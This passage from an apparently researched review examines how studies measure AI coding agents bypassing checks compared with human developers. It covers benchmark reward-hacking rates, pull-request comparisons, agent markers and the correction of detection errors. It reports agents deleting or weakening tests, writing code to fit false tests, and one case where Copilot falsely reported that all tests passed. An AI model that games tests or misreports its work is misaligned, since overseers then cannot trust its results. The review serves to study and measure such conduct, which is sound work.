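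How serious conduct must be to count probably affects the reported rate most. In *Incident-Arena*, the harshest judge's rate falls from 68.3% to 3.2% on the same runs when only the more serious conduct counts. That drop is larger than the gap between the rate of serious conduct in *Incident-Arena* and the rate of submitted bypasses in *SWE-Marathon*.

Changing the unit can also make the same runs look better or worse. *SWE-Marathon* also classified 526 failures from part of the benchmark and attributed 81 (15.4%) to reward hacking. With GPT-5.5, reward hacking accounted for 57% of failures in the open-source harness Terminus 2 and 24% in OpenAI's Codex. These shares depend on how often the agents failed for other reasons, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 cheated more than twice as often in Terminus 2.

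Task difficulty very likely contributes, though these audits can't isolate its effect. Every combination in *SWE-Marathon* solved fewer than 30% of the tasks, whereas TDFlow passed the tests on 89% to 94% of the tasks it could run. An agent that can solve a task honestly has less reason to bypass the checks. But the two studies also used different models and gave them different permissions, and an agent that can't edit the test folder will rarely tamper with tests, however hard the task is.

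Newer models do not have consistently higher or lower rates. TDFlow's low figure comes from models released in 2025, and METR detected the most cheating in a model released in 2026. Yet in Luo and colleagues' audit, Fable 5.1 had far fewer violations than Fable 5. The Qwen team sharply changed its model's rate by penalising certain shortcuts, so a model's training probably predicts its rate better than its release date does. A rate for "agents" in general will therefore change whenever developers switch models, even if their projects and checks stay the same.

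## What do comparisons of agent and human pull requests show?

Many GitHub projects now merge pull requests from both agents and developers, so researchers can compare the two groups doing ordinary work. They found that agents add tests more often than developers, delete them less often, and rarely have their work reviewed only by people. But they haven't established which group bypasses checks more often, because they mostly counted test changes, merges and comments, and few of those are bypasses.

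### AIDev and the first comparisons

Most of the early comparisons draw on one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests by Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code from 116,211 repositories, up to August 2025. Li and colleagues identified most of them by a single sign, such as a branch name starting with "copilot/". For 33,596 of the pull requests, from repositories with more than 100 stars, the dataset also includes comments, review verdicts and file changes. Their questions for future research include whether agents' pull requests conform to CI checks.

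AIDev has far fewer pull requests by people (6,618) than by agents, and some of those attributed to people are mislabelled. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, searched the human group for bot accounts and mentions of agents, checked the matches by hand, and removed 1,044 pull requests, or about 16%. Leaving mislabelled pull requests in the data tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

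One of the first comparisons, *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), examined tests in 6,582 agent and 3,122 human pull requests in four programming languages. Agents changed tests in 42.9% of their pull requests and developers in 40.0%. The researchers also read a sample of 633 pull requests that changed tests. Developers modified existing tests alongside production code in 43.5% of theirs, compared with 20.6% for agents. Both groups rarely deleted tests alongside changes to production code. Developers did so in 14 of 294 pull requests and agents in 3 of 339.

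Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by human developers in Python projects. Most differences were small, and the agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as the developers' or less often. This is reassuring about the code, but it doesn't show how often agents bypass checks, because a bypass doesn't always cause a bug.

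### Test changes in 391 Java repositories

In October 2026, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, published a much larger comparison. They searched GitHub for Java repositories with traces of the same five agents, and collected the pull requests that these repositories had opened and merged between January 2025 and April 2026. They then sorted the pull requests in two steps:

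1. A pull request counts as agent-supported if its branch name, label or author matches a known agent.
2. If none of these match, it still counts if an agent is the author or co-author of a commit that changes a Java file.

The researchers discarded work by other agents and by bots, and treated the rest as human-authored, although some of it may come from agents that left no trace. They kept the 391 repositories with at least ten pull requests of each kind, which gave them 18,375 agent-supported and 95,759 human-authored pull requests. In an agent-supported pull request, a developer may have chosen the task, rewritten part of the code or asked for changes during review, and the data can't separate these contributions from the agent's. Most of the repositories are small, with a median of three stars and three pull request contributors.

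When the researchers pooled all the pull requests, the groups looked almost identical, with 60.1% of agent-supported and 59.4% of human-authored pull requests changing tests. But agents do more of their work in repositories where pull requests change tests less often, so the researchers also compared the groups within each repository, using a *mixed-effects model*. This kind of model gives each repository its own baseline, meaning how often its developers' pull requests change tests, and its own gap between agents and developers. It assumes that the gaps vary around a common average, and estimates that average and how widely the gaps vary. It also adjusts for size, because a larger change is more likely to include tests. If *p* is the probability that a pull request changes tests, the model is:

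log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = repository's baseline + (average gap + repository's own deviation) × agent + *b* × log(lines changed)

Here "agent" is 1 for agent-supported work and 0 for human-authored work, and *b* is the effect of size.

The *odds*, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a change of 50 lines in a typical repository, the model predicts that 56.4% of agent-supported and 43.8% of human-authored pull requests change tests. The odds are 56.4 ÷ 43.6 = 1.29 for agents and 43.8 ÷ 56.2 = 0.78 for developers. Dividing the agents' odds by the developers' gives an *odds ratio* of about 1.65, the study's average (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 1.88).

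In this example, an odds ratio of 1.65 means that agents change tests 29% more often, not 65%. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates when an event is rare, but the difference grows as the event becomes more common.

Individual projects also differ widely from the average. Milanese and colleagues estimate that agents change tests more often than developers in about 70% of repositories. They expect 95% of repositories to have odds ratios between 0.24 and 11.33, so in some projects agents change tests far less often than developers.

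### Why fewer deletions don't establish fewer bypasses

Within a repository, agents were more likely than developers to add tests (odds ratios 1.50 to 1.58) and less likely to modify (0.70 to 0.76) or delete (0.51 to 0.77) existing ones. The table shows the predicted share, in a typical repository, of pull requests that delete at least one test. A test is linked to a production change if it calls code that the same pull request changes.

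| Kind of deletion | Developers | Agents | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a pull request that changes only tests | 8.1% | 4.6% | 0.51 |
| Alongside production changes, test linked to them | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.77 |
| Alongside production changes, no link found | 7.2% | 4.6% | 0.61 |

The gap is smallest for linked tests, which often have to be deleted because of the change itself, for example when it removes the function being tested. Agents may therefore delete tests mainly when they have to, and do less tidying than developers. A benchmark cited by Milanese and colleagues is consistent with this. Agents repaired failing tests but did worst on outdated tests that still passed, because they mostly reacted to failures.

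Most of the deletions in Bhatta and colleagues' study were tidying. If the difference between agents and developers is mostly in tidying too, it is weak evidence about bypasses. For example, if 2% of developers' unlinked deletions and 10% of agents' were bypasses, developers would bypass a test this way in about 0.14% of these pull requests and agents in about 0.46%, even though agents delete fewer tests. Based on the last row of the table, the two bypass rates would be equal if the share of deletions that were bypasses was only about 1.6 times as high for agents as for developers.

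Deletion is also only one way past a failing test, and agents may prefer others. In the experiment with 44 model versions, agents nearly always wrote code to fit the false test, which a count of deleted tests would miss. The Java study does not record which tests were failing, so it cannot show how often either group deletes a test that blocks its work. It also covers only merged pull requests, so it leaves out deletions that reviewers rejected or reversed.

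A test that stays in place but loses its checks is a more direct sign of a bypass. Milanese and colleagues counted the modified tests that had at least one check before the pull request and none after it. They found 458 among the tests that agents modified (0.79%) and 1,658 among those that developers modified (0.49%). By these raw figures, agents remove all of a test's checks about 1.6 times as often as developers do.

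However, a few pull requests and repositories account for most of the cases. The model gives the opposite result for a typical repository (an odds ratio of 0.008), although agents removed the checks more often than developers in an estimated 22% of repositories. Some of the cases may also be harmless, because the study counts a check as removed even if the author only moved it into a helper function. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers, and that seems right given such contradictory results.

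Agents and human developers differ little in their smaller edits to tests. Agents removed or rewrote at least one assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified, and developers did so in 13.9%. These figures include any edit that changed an expected value to match faulty code, but also any that corrected a wrong value or made the check stricter.

Agents' new tests lacked a check less often than developers' did (6.4% compared with 10.6%). A test with no check can fail only if the code crashes. Part of this gap may arise because developers more often put their checks in helper functions.

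The researchers could also run the tests before and after each change in 95 of the repositories. Where a pull request changed both tests and production code, the tests covered about half of the changed classes for both agents and developers. Where it changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 44.5% of the classes they ran, compared with 55.6% for the developers' tests. The second result is uncertain because only 11 repositories had test-only pull requests from both groups. Neither result shows how often anyone merged a change despite a failing coverage check.

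### Infrastructure code and merge rates

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examines pull requests that change infrastructure code, the files that define a project's servers, networks and access rights so that a tool such as Terraform can set them up automatically. It covers 349,156 pull requests from 49,241 repositories, opened between January 2025 and May 2026.

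Barrak and colleagues call an agent *disclosed* if its account opened the pull request or the pull request's data identify it. They call it *silent* if the pull request appears to come from a developer but one of its commits contains a trace of the agent, such as a co-author line. Silent agents outnumbered disclosed ones by 2.6 to 1, so researchers who didn't check the commits would have counted most of the agents' work as human.

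| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Difference from developers within the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 199,343 | 78.9% | |
| Silent agents | 27,842 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |
| Automation bots | 111,192 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |

Silent agents' overall merge rate is 8.5 percentage points above the developers', but within the same repository, after adjustment for size, tool and month, it is 4.0 points below. Developers tend to use silent agents in projects that merge a larger share of all pull requests. Maintainers merged 86.2% of human pull requests in repositories that also had silent-agent ones, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

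Bots can also distort the comparison. They mostly propose dependency updates, and maintainers close many of these because a newer version has come out. If Barrak and colleagues had left the bots in the human group, its merge rate would have dropped from 78.9% to about 69%, and both kinds of agent would have appeared to do better than people.

Merge rates don't measure how often agents bypass checks, so a lower merge rate for agents doesn't show that maintainers caught them doing so. The researchers read 60 refused agent pull requests, all of types that maintainers merged less often. They could find no reason for the closure in 27 of them, and the reason explicitly concerned agent-generated work in only 4.

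The study's matched pairs are a more useful model for comparing bypasses. The researchers paired each agent pull request with the human one closest to it in time from the same repository, at most 90 days apart. In 2,645 pairs that changed Terraform files for Amazon's cloud, they looked for signs of wasteful or poorly organised infrastructure, such as oversized servers or logs that are never deleted. Agents introduced at least one such problem in 10.4% of the pairs and developers in 10.3%.

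The odds ratio is based only on pairs in which one side introduced a problem and the other did not. The agent alone introduced a problem in 179 pairs and the developer alone did in 176, so the odds ratio is 179 ÷ 176 = 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.25). None of these problems is a bypass, but researchers could build pairs the same way and count suppressed warnings or disabled tests.

### Do people review agents' work less often?

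Two studies seem to disagree about how often agent pull requests are reviewed. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 agent and 5,574 human pull requests from the same repositories and found that agent pull requests were slightly more likely to receive a review. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) found that agent pull requests were much less likely than human ones to be reviewed by a person.

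| Measure | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Any review, including by an AI reviewer (Duma and colleagues) | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Review involving a person (Duma and colleagues) | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Review by people only (Duma and colleagues) | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Review by a person other than the author, for outside contributors' pull requests (Soualhi and Suleiman) | 63.6% | 82.7% |

Soualhi and Suleiman report that agthe odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents' pull requests than for developers' (odds ratio 0.363), after adjusting for size, test changes and the project's popularity. The difference looks smaller in percentages. People reviewed 82.7% of developers' pull requests and 63.6% of agents', a relative drop of less than a quarter.

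Much of the disagreement between the two studies arises because Duma and colleagues count AI reviewers and Soualhi and Suleiman don't. Without AI reviewers, Duma and colleagues' figures for agents and developers are almost equal, but a large gap remains between the two studies.

Approvals probably explain part of that gap. Duma and colleagues treat an approval without a comment as no review. They analysed 39,122 comments on agents' pull requests in popular repositories. This is exactly the number of discussion comments in AIDev, which stores another 28,875 formal verdicts separately. Soualhi and Suleiman count formal reviews. If maintainers often approve a developer's work without commenting, developers would have a clear lead in Soualhi and Suleiman's study but none in Duma and colleagues'.

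The studies also cover different pull requests. Soualhi and Suleiman's figures cover only merged pull requests from people and agents with no formal role in the project. Their adjustment does not compare agents and developers within the same repository, so some of the difference may come from which projects use agents. An agent's account may also count as an outsider even when a maintainer gave it the task, and that maintainer may see no need to write a formal review.

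Duma and colleagues compare agents' and developers' pull requests from the same set of repositories but don't adjust for size. They also count instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a linter error, as human participation. Such instructions made up 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests and under 2% of their comments on developers' pull requests. Without them, the share of agents' pull requests with a human review would probably be somewhat lower than 30.1%.

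Together, the studies suggest that agents' pull requests get less independent human review than developers' do, though the size of the difference is uncertain. In the clearest result, human review without AI help was about a third as common for agents' pull requests as for developers'.

However, a missing review usually doesn't mean that the agent bypassed a check. If a project requires another person's approval and a maintainer merges an agent's code without it, the maintainer has bypassed the check. The agent does so only if it merges the code itself or gets around the rule in some other way.

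The developer who merges an agent's pull request is often the one who assigned the task. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 6,819 accepted agent pull requests from 2025, and this was true of 6,337 of them (93%). These developers may well have read the code before merging it, but an independent reviewer may not have.

### Merging agents' work on failed checks

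Cynthia and colleagues also examined the CI results that those 6,337 pull requests had when developers merged them. They divided the developers into core members, roughly the most active fifth, and peripheral members.

| CI result at the merge | Peripheral developers | Core developers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Failed | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| No check ran | 19.1% | 11.2% |

The rows add up to about 80%, so roughly a fifth of the pull requests had some other result. Across the two groups combined, developers merged about 19% of the agents' pull requests with a failed result.

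In one case, a peripheral developer asked Copilot to move a set of interface tests to a new framework, and the build failed. Copilot pushed a correction and falsely reported that all tests were passing. After several more attempts, the developer merged the change with two integration checks still failing. Copilot's false report may have made the bypass more likely, but the developer could see the failures and chose to merge.

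The study has no human-authored pull requests. Yu and colleagues' data from 2014 and earlier offer a rough reference, since developers merged 7.0% of all their accepted pull requests with a failed build. The agents' rate is almost three times as high, but the two rates are measured too differently to show how much more lenient maintainers are with agents. Yu and colleagues looked at the result of one CI service, whereas the agents' pull requests went through eight or nine check runs on average, and a single failure could make the whole result a failure. If eight independent checks each failed only 2.8% of the time, about 20% of pull requests would have at least one failure. Many of those checks may also have been optional, so failing them would not have blocked a merge.

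The pull requests with no check runs are just as ambiguous. Some may have skipped a required build, but others probably came from projects with no automated checks for that kind of change.

### Which bypasses still lack a comparison

The earlier study by Milanese and colleagues has a nearly direct comparison for disabled tests, but it is unusable because of what is almost certainly a copying error. The study measured the net change in several signs of poor test design, including ignored tests. The agents' results for ignored tests are identical in every column to their results for unexplained numbers in tests.

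Their later study used a detector for 21 such signs. Only two differed significantly between agents and developers, and neither concerns disabled tests. The net change in disabled tests would be a poor measure anyway, because a pull request that disables one test and re-enables another scores zero. Kim and colleagues' tool already recognises disabled Java tests, so running it on the 391 repositories would give a better first comparison.

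Soualhi and Suleiman come closest to comparing how often agents and developers weaken CI settings. In the dataset that includes both groups, 4.6% of agents' merged pull requests changed both application code and infrastructure files, compared with 3.3% of developers'. Most of the agents' infrastructure changes involved CI configuration. But an edit to a CI file can add a check or remove one, and the researchers did not record which edits weakened the settings.

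It is also unclear whether reviewers look harder at these changes. In one of the study's two datasets, 53.1% of agents' pull requests with infrastructure changes received a formal review, compared with 47.5% of those without. In the other, the share was lower for pull requests with infrastructure changes (36.2% versus 52.5%), but that comparison rests on only 80 matched pairs.

None of these studies compares how often agents and developers suppress warnings or loosen types, for example by declaring that a variable can hold any value so that the type checker no longer reports an error. Milanese and colleagues cite research in which projects that adopted Cursor had a lasting increase in static-analysis warnings compared with similar projects. That research counted only warnings that remained visible, so suppressing a warning would have lowered the count.

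| Bypass | Closest comparison in these studies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling a test | Net change in ignored tests | Reliable figures for agents |
| Deleting a failing test | All deleted tests | Whether the test was failing |
| Weakening an assertion | Assertions removed or rewritten; tests that lost every check | Whether the new version checks less |
| Writing code to fit a test's inputs | None | Any count for either group |
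| Suppressing a warning or loosening a type | None | Any count for either group |
| Weakening CI settings | Infrastructure files changed alongside application code | Whether the edit loosened a check |
| Skipping a build | Agents' pull requests merged with no check run | A human group, and whether the project required a build |
| Merging on a failed check | Agents' pull requests merged with a failed result | A human group from the same repositories |
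| Merging without review | Reviews and comments by people | Whether the project required a review |
| Ignoring a written instruction | None | Any count for either group |

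## Can the records show who bypassed a check?

Comparing agents' pull requests with developers' requires deciding who wrote each one and whether it contains a bypass. Public repositories often lack the evidence to decide either. Mistakes about authorship usually make agents and developers look more alike than they are. Mistakes about bypasses can do the same, or they can create a difference that doesn't exist.

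### How researchers identify agents' work

Researchers identify agents' work by *agent markers*, the traces that an agent leaves in a repository. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues markers for more than 30 tools. An agent may name itself as co-author in the commit message, work on a branch whose name begins with `codex/` or `claude/`, label the pull request, or act through its own account. A project may also contain an agent instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md`, but the file shows only that somebody set up the agent, not which changes the agent wrote.

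More than 40% of the projects with some marker had no marked commits. Some developers commit the agent's work themselves, and others turn off the co-author line. Robbes and colleagues also found instruction files in which developers told the agent never to sign a commit. Even a marked commit doesn't show how closely a developer supervised the agent, because the repository stores only the result.

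Each kind of marker also identifies a different part of the agents' work. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined two kinds and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in public repositories up to late 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Even the larger figure is a minimum, because it excludes commits without a marker. The AIDev dataset contains 814,522 pull requests by Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. They attribute this to squash merges, which can erase the agent's name from the commit record.

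The choice of marker also affects which tasks a study includes. Devin both opens pull requests and commits directly, so we can compare the two for the same agent. Among the changes whose titles gave a type, new features made up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its direct commits. An agent probably runs into failing tests more often when fixing bugs than when adding features. Two studies of the same agent could therefore find different bypass rates just because they used different markers.

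Some markers are wrong. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples by hand and found that every match on an agent's own account was correct, compared with 75% to 91% of matches on message text and 79% to 87% of matches on author names. Some of the false matches were people named Claude. In 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code produced false markers on a large scale. Rudra reports on the website It's FOSS that a setting introduced in March, initially off, could add "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits. Microsoft later turned it on by default, and according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*, the line then appeared on commits by developers who had disabled Copilot and hadn't used it. Microsoft turned the setting off again in version 1.119.

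Missing markers have already affected the published comparisons. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) found that at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human in AIDev disclose an agent's help in their own text or commits. Duma and colleagues, who also searched for bot accounts, removed 16%. Neither search could find undisclosed agent work. Claude Code pull requests can be identified in AIDev only by the lines the agent adds to them, so if a developer deletes those lines, the pull request appears to be human work.

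### Markers at one company

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compares markers with saved records of what the agents did. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software, and studied the 786 pull requests the company merged between July and October 2026. A bot that updates dependencies opened 63 of them. Manji associates 657 of the rest with agents, but only 229 of those (35%) had an explicit marker.

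Manji attributed the other 428 pull requests to agents, inferring this from the account that opened them, which was Manji's own but was used by agents for nearly everything. Transcripts from the time survive for 342 of the 428, and for 330 of those they include the command an agent used to open the pull request. This is good evidence that an agent was involved, but not of how much code it wrote.

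Whether a pull request had a marker depended more on how people had set up their agents than on who wrote the code. Of the 487 pull requests from the lead's account, 59 (12%) had one, compared with 170 of the 236 (72%) from the two engineers' accounts. Comparing marked with unmarked pull requests in this repository would therefore mostly compare the engineers with the lead. Limiting a comparison to a single repository can't correct for this.

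The account records also couldn't show who had made a decision, because agents acted through people's accounts. GitHub recorded the same account whether the person had decided something or left it to the agent. A bypass under a developer's name in such a project may have been made by the developer, by the agent on its own, or by the agent on the developer's instructions.

### How missing markers shrink a difference

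Suppose developers and agents each open 1,000 pull requests, and developers bypass a check in 2% of theirs and agents in 6% (both rates are invented). Only 35% of the agents' pull requests have a marker, as at Bashi AI, and the researchers count every unmarked pull request as human.

| Group | Pull requests | Bypasses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, in reality | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Agents, in reality | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
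| Pull requests with an agent marker | 350 | 21 | 6.0% |
| Pull requests without one | 1,650 | 59 | 3.6% |

The agents' rate is still correct, but the "human" group now includes 650 of the agents' pull requests, which raises its rate from 2% to 3.6%. Agents therefore appear to bypass checks 1.7 times as often as humans, instead of three times as often. The error grows as agents write a larger share of the pull requests. If they wrote 1,800 of the 2,000, the "human" rate would be 5.4%, and the difference would almost disappear.

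False agent markers shrink the measured gap further. If, in the original example, a fault like the one in VS Code put an agent marker on 10% of the developers' pull requests, the measured rates would be 5.1% for agents and 3.7% for developers, a ratio of 1.4.

Researchers can undo the first error if they know what share of the "human" group is really agents' work. If that share is *u*, then:

true human rate = (observed human rate − *u* × agents' rate) ÷ (1 − *u*)

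In the example, *u* is 650 ÷ 1,650, or 39.4%, and the formula gives (3.58% − 0.394 × 6%) ÷ 0.606 = 2%. But *u* is hard to find. One start-up's figure of 35% can't be applied to other projects, and Manji could calculate it only because the transcripts existed.

The formula also assumes that agents bypass checks equally often with and without a marker. This may be wrong, because a team that supervises its agents carefully may also label their work more carefully. Suppose the agents still produce 60 bypasses, but only seven are in the 350 marked pull requests. The marked group's rate is then 2%, and the unmarked group's is 4.4%, because it contains the agents' other 53 bypasses and the developers' 20. Developers would appear to bypass checks more than twice as often as agents, although the agents' rate is three times theirs.

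### Recognising agents without markers

Software might be able to recognise agents' unmarked commits from their content. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They removed the markers from agents' commits and trained several programs to tell these from commits that never had them. The best program found about half of the agents' commits in repositories it hadn't been trained on. But agents had written only 5.9% of the commits there, and only a third of the commits the program flagged were by agents.

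The true proportion may be somewhat higher, since some of the "human" commits the program flagged could be agents' work that never had a marker. Even so, the program would be a poor way to sort commits for a study of bypasses, because it relies mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical repository, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for developers. Bigger changes have more room for a bypass, so assigning them to agents could by itself raise the agents' measured bypass rate.

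A program that detects commits from the agents it was trained on can miss those from a new agent. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, one program detected 0.5% of Claude Code's commits at the threshold they had chosen using the other agents. Ghaleb reports much better figures for distinguishing agents' pull requests from developers', but the sample had equal numbers of each. When agents wrote few of the commits, even a small error rate on human commits can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

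Commits from before coding agents are a poor substitute for developers' own current commits. Horikawa and colleagues found that the current ones have longer messages and more changed lines per file than those from 2020 and 2021. Recording authorship when a commit is made would be more reliable. They suggest that a project could require contributors to disclose an agent's work and have CI check for the disclosure, though this check can't confirm that the disclosure is true.

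### Mistaking a change for a bypass

Any program or person looking for bypasses will miss some and flag some clean changes by mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of real bypasses flagged, and *specificity* is the share of clean changes not flagged.

Keyword rules take the least work. Khosravani and Mockus labelled a commit as a bug fix if its message contained certain words, and tested the rule on 288 independently judged commits. The rule found 82% of the real bug fixes, and 91% of the commits it flagged were real ones. Those are good results for such a simple rule, but they don't report separate figures for agents and developers, and the rule may not work equally well for both. A 73-word message is much more likely to contain "fix" or "error" than a 10-word one. In the same projects, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits and 41.8% of developers' matched the rule, and part of that gap may come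 from message length. A rule that looked for "skip" or "disable" in commit messages would have the same weakness.

Human raters can read the change itself, but they don't always agree. Deshpande and colleagues built a benchmark called TRACE from their categories of reward hacking. It has 517 trajectories, 249 of them clean, which a language model wrote and three software engineers reviewed. They measured the engineers' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would occur by chance:

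kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The engineers reached 0.776 on whether a trajectory contained a hack and 0.820 on its type. With hacks in about half of the trajectories, 0.776 corresponds to agreeing about 89% of the time. The same percentage would mean much less where bypasses are rare. If two raters each flag 1% of changes at random, they will agree on 98% of all changes, so agreement on 99% would give a kappa of only 0.5.

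Real cases are probably harder to label than those in TRACE. The engineers rejected about 19% of the trajectories the model produced and kept only those they found convincing. The two raters who labelled real runs in Luo and colleagues' audit agreed less often than these engineers, though having three labels to choose from may also have lowered their agreement.

Model judges did considerably worse on TRACE. The best, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one run at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These figures are *macro F1* scores, not the share of hacks it caught. An F1 score combines the share of real cases a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and macro F1 averages the scores for hacks and for clean runs. With TRACE's mix, a judge that called every run clean would score about 33%, so 45% is only about 12 points better. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged a clean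 run when it judged runs singly, but it missed most of the hacks. A study that used it this way would find very few bypasses in either group, but could be confident about each one it found.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because models that overlook the same hacks will agree. The three best models agreed with one another on 90.9% of cases, and when a model judged the same trajectories again, it repeated its verdict about 90% of the time. The models often accepted a hack because the user in the trajectory had accepted it, or because the agent had openly described what it was doing. A developer's commit usually has no such conversation attached, so a judge could be more lenient with agents for a reason unrelated to the code.

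A judge's accuracy can also depend on the other runs in the batch. The models identified the type of hack more accurately when 90% of the runs in a batch were clean than when 25% were. If a study puts agents' work in one batch and developers' in another, the judge may be less accurate for whichever group has more bypasses. Mixing the two in every batch avoids this. These models all date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may be better, but a study would still need to measure the errors of the judge it used.

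### Correcting the count

When bypasses are rare, even small detection error rates matter. Suppose 1% of 10,000 changes contain a bypass, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

| | Changes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a bypass | 100 | 90 |
| Clean | 9,900 | 297 |
| Total | 10,000 | 387 |

The detector classifies about 97% of the changes correctly, but it reports a rate of 3.9%, almost four times the true rate. About three in four of its flags (297 of 387) are false.

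The Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, recovers the true rate. The observed rate is the sum of the correct flags and the false ones:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 ÷ 0.87 = 0.01, or 1%.

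The estimated true rate depends heavily on the detector's specificity. Researchers would estimate 0.4% if they assumed a specificity of 96.5%, and 1.6% if they assumed 97.5%. At 96%, the formula gives a negative rate. To measure a specificity of about 97% to within half a percentage point, they would have to test the detector on roughly 4,500 clean changes, 18 times as many as TRACE has.

It is often easier to read every flagged change. In the example, that means reading 387 changes and discarding the 297 false flags, which leaves 90 bypasses, or 0.9% of all changes. The researchers can then estimate how many bypasses the detector missed by reading a sample of the unflagged changes. That sample has to be large, because only ten of the 9,613 unflagged changes in the example are bypasses. The results also depend on how accurately people judge the changes they read, so their error rate needs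 measuring too.

A detector with the same error rates for both groups makes them look more alike. If developers' true rate is 1% and agents' is 3%, this detector would flag 3.9% of developers' changes and 5.6% of agents', turning a ratio of 3 into 1.4. If the error rates differ between groups, the detector can show a gap that doesn't exist. For example, if both true rates are 1% but the specificity is 97% for developers' changes and 94% for agents', it would flag 3.9% and 6.8%. The correction therefore needs a separate sensitivity and specificity for each group, which requires hand-checking changes from both.

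### Giving raters the same evidence

The largest difference in errors probably comes from the records, because agents' trajectories contain evidence that developers' commits lack. Suppose both groups bypass checks in 20 of 1,000 changes. Raters who read trajectories might find 18 of the agents' bypasses, while raters who read only commits might find 8 of the developers'. The agents would then seem to bypass checks more than twice as often, even if raters flagged nothing falsely. This difference in records is why the audits of trajectories have no human counterpart. Outsiders may be unable to read an agent's session even when it produced a public pull request. For example, Robbes and colleagues note that Codex links its pull requests to detailed logs that aren't publicly accessible.

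To compare the groups fairly, researchers should judge both on the same evidence, such as the code before and after each change and the results of the checks. The same raters should score every change without knowing who wrote it. This leaves out the agents' full trajectories, but researchers can still compare a sample of them with the raters' verdicts to estimate what share of the agents' bypasses is invisible in the final code. That share may be different for developers.

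Raters who can guess the author may judge the work differently. Horikawa and colleagues describe how the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. The contributor said that AI tools had only completed lines of code, and nothing in the repository could show whether this was true. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment.

Hiding the author takes more than deleting the co-author line. Ghaleb also removed links to the tools, their standard templates, and any mention of their names, which occasionally meant deleting an unrelated word such as a database "cursor". Even then, the length of a message can reveal an agent, so it is safer to show raters only the code. When Horikawa and colleagues matched commits by size and gave a program only the code changes, it ranked an agent's commit as more likely to be agent-written than a developer's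 about 53% of the time for Claude Code and 55% for Copilot, where guessing would give 50%. People may do better than the program, so a study should ask its raters to guess each author and report how often they were right.

Without the message, though, raters can't see why someone disabled a test, and they need the reason to tell whether the bypass was permitted. Someone outside the rating team could summarise each stated reason in neutral language, keeping the summaries similar in length.

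Blinded raters still reject some good work, and researchers can measure how much only by giving them work known to be good. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) did this for code review. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by agents and 47 patches by people that the projects had merged years before or otherwise accepted as the fix. The maintainers knew some patches came from people, but not which ones. They approved only 68% of the human patches.

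Some of those rejections may have been justified, because a project's standards can change. But the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable, so many of the disagreements were probably about details. An agent with a 34% approval rate was half as successful as people, whose rate was 68%, but it would have looked only a third as successful if METR had assumed that all human patches would pass. Across the agents, adjusting for the human approval rate reduced the average gap between the automated grader's pass rate and the maintainers' from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2.

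The human approval rate is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the agent with a 34% approval rate at between 43% and 63% of the human level. METR acknowledges that the blinding was imperfect, because a maintainer might remember a merged patch or recognise an agent's style. It also cautions that the study did not compare people and agents on equal terms, since the agents had one attempt and developers can usually revise their work after feedback.

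Raters looking for bypasses could be just as strict. They might wrongly flag even 5% of clean changes. If researchers had them rate only the agents' work and assumed that accepted human code was clean, the agents would appear to have a bypass rate of about 5% even if they had bypassed nothing, while the human rate would be set at zero. Having the same raters review human changes would reveal this error, so researchers wouldn't attribute it to the agents' behaviour.

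## How does the choice of tasks and projects distort the comparison?

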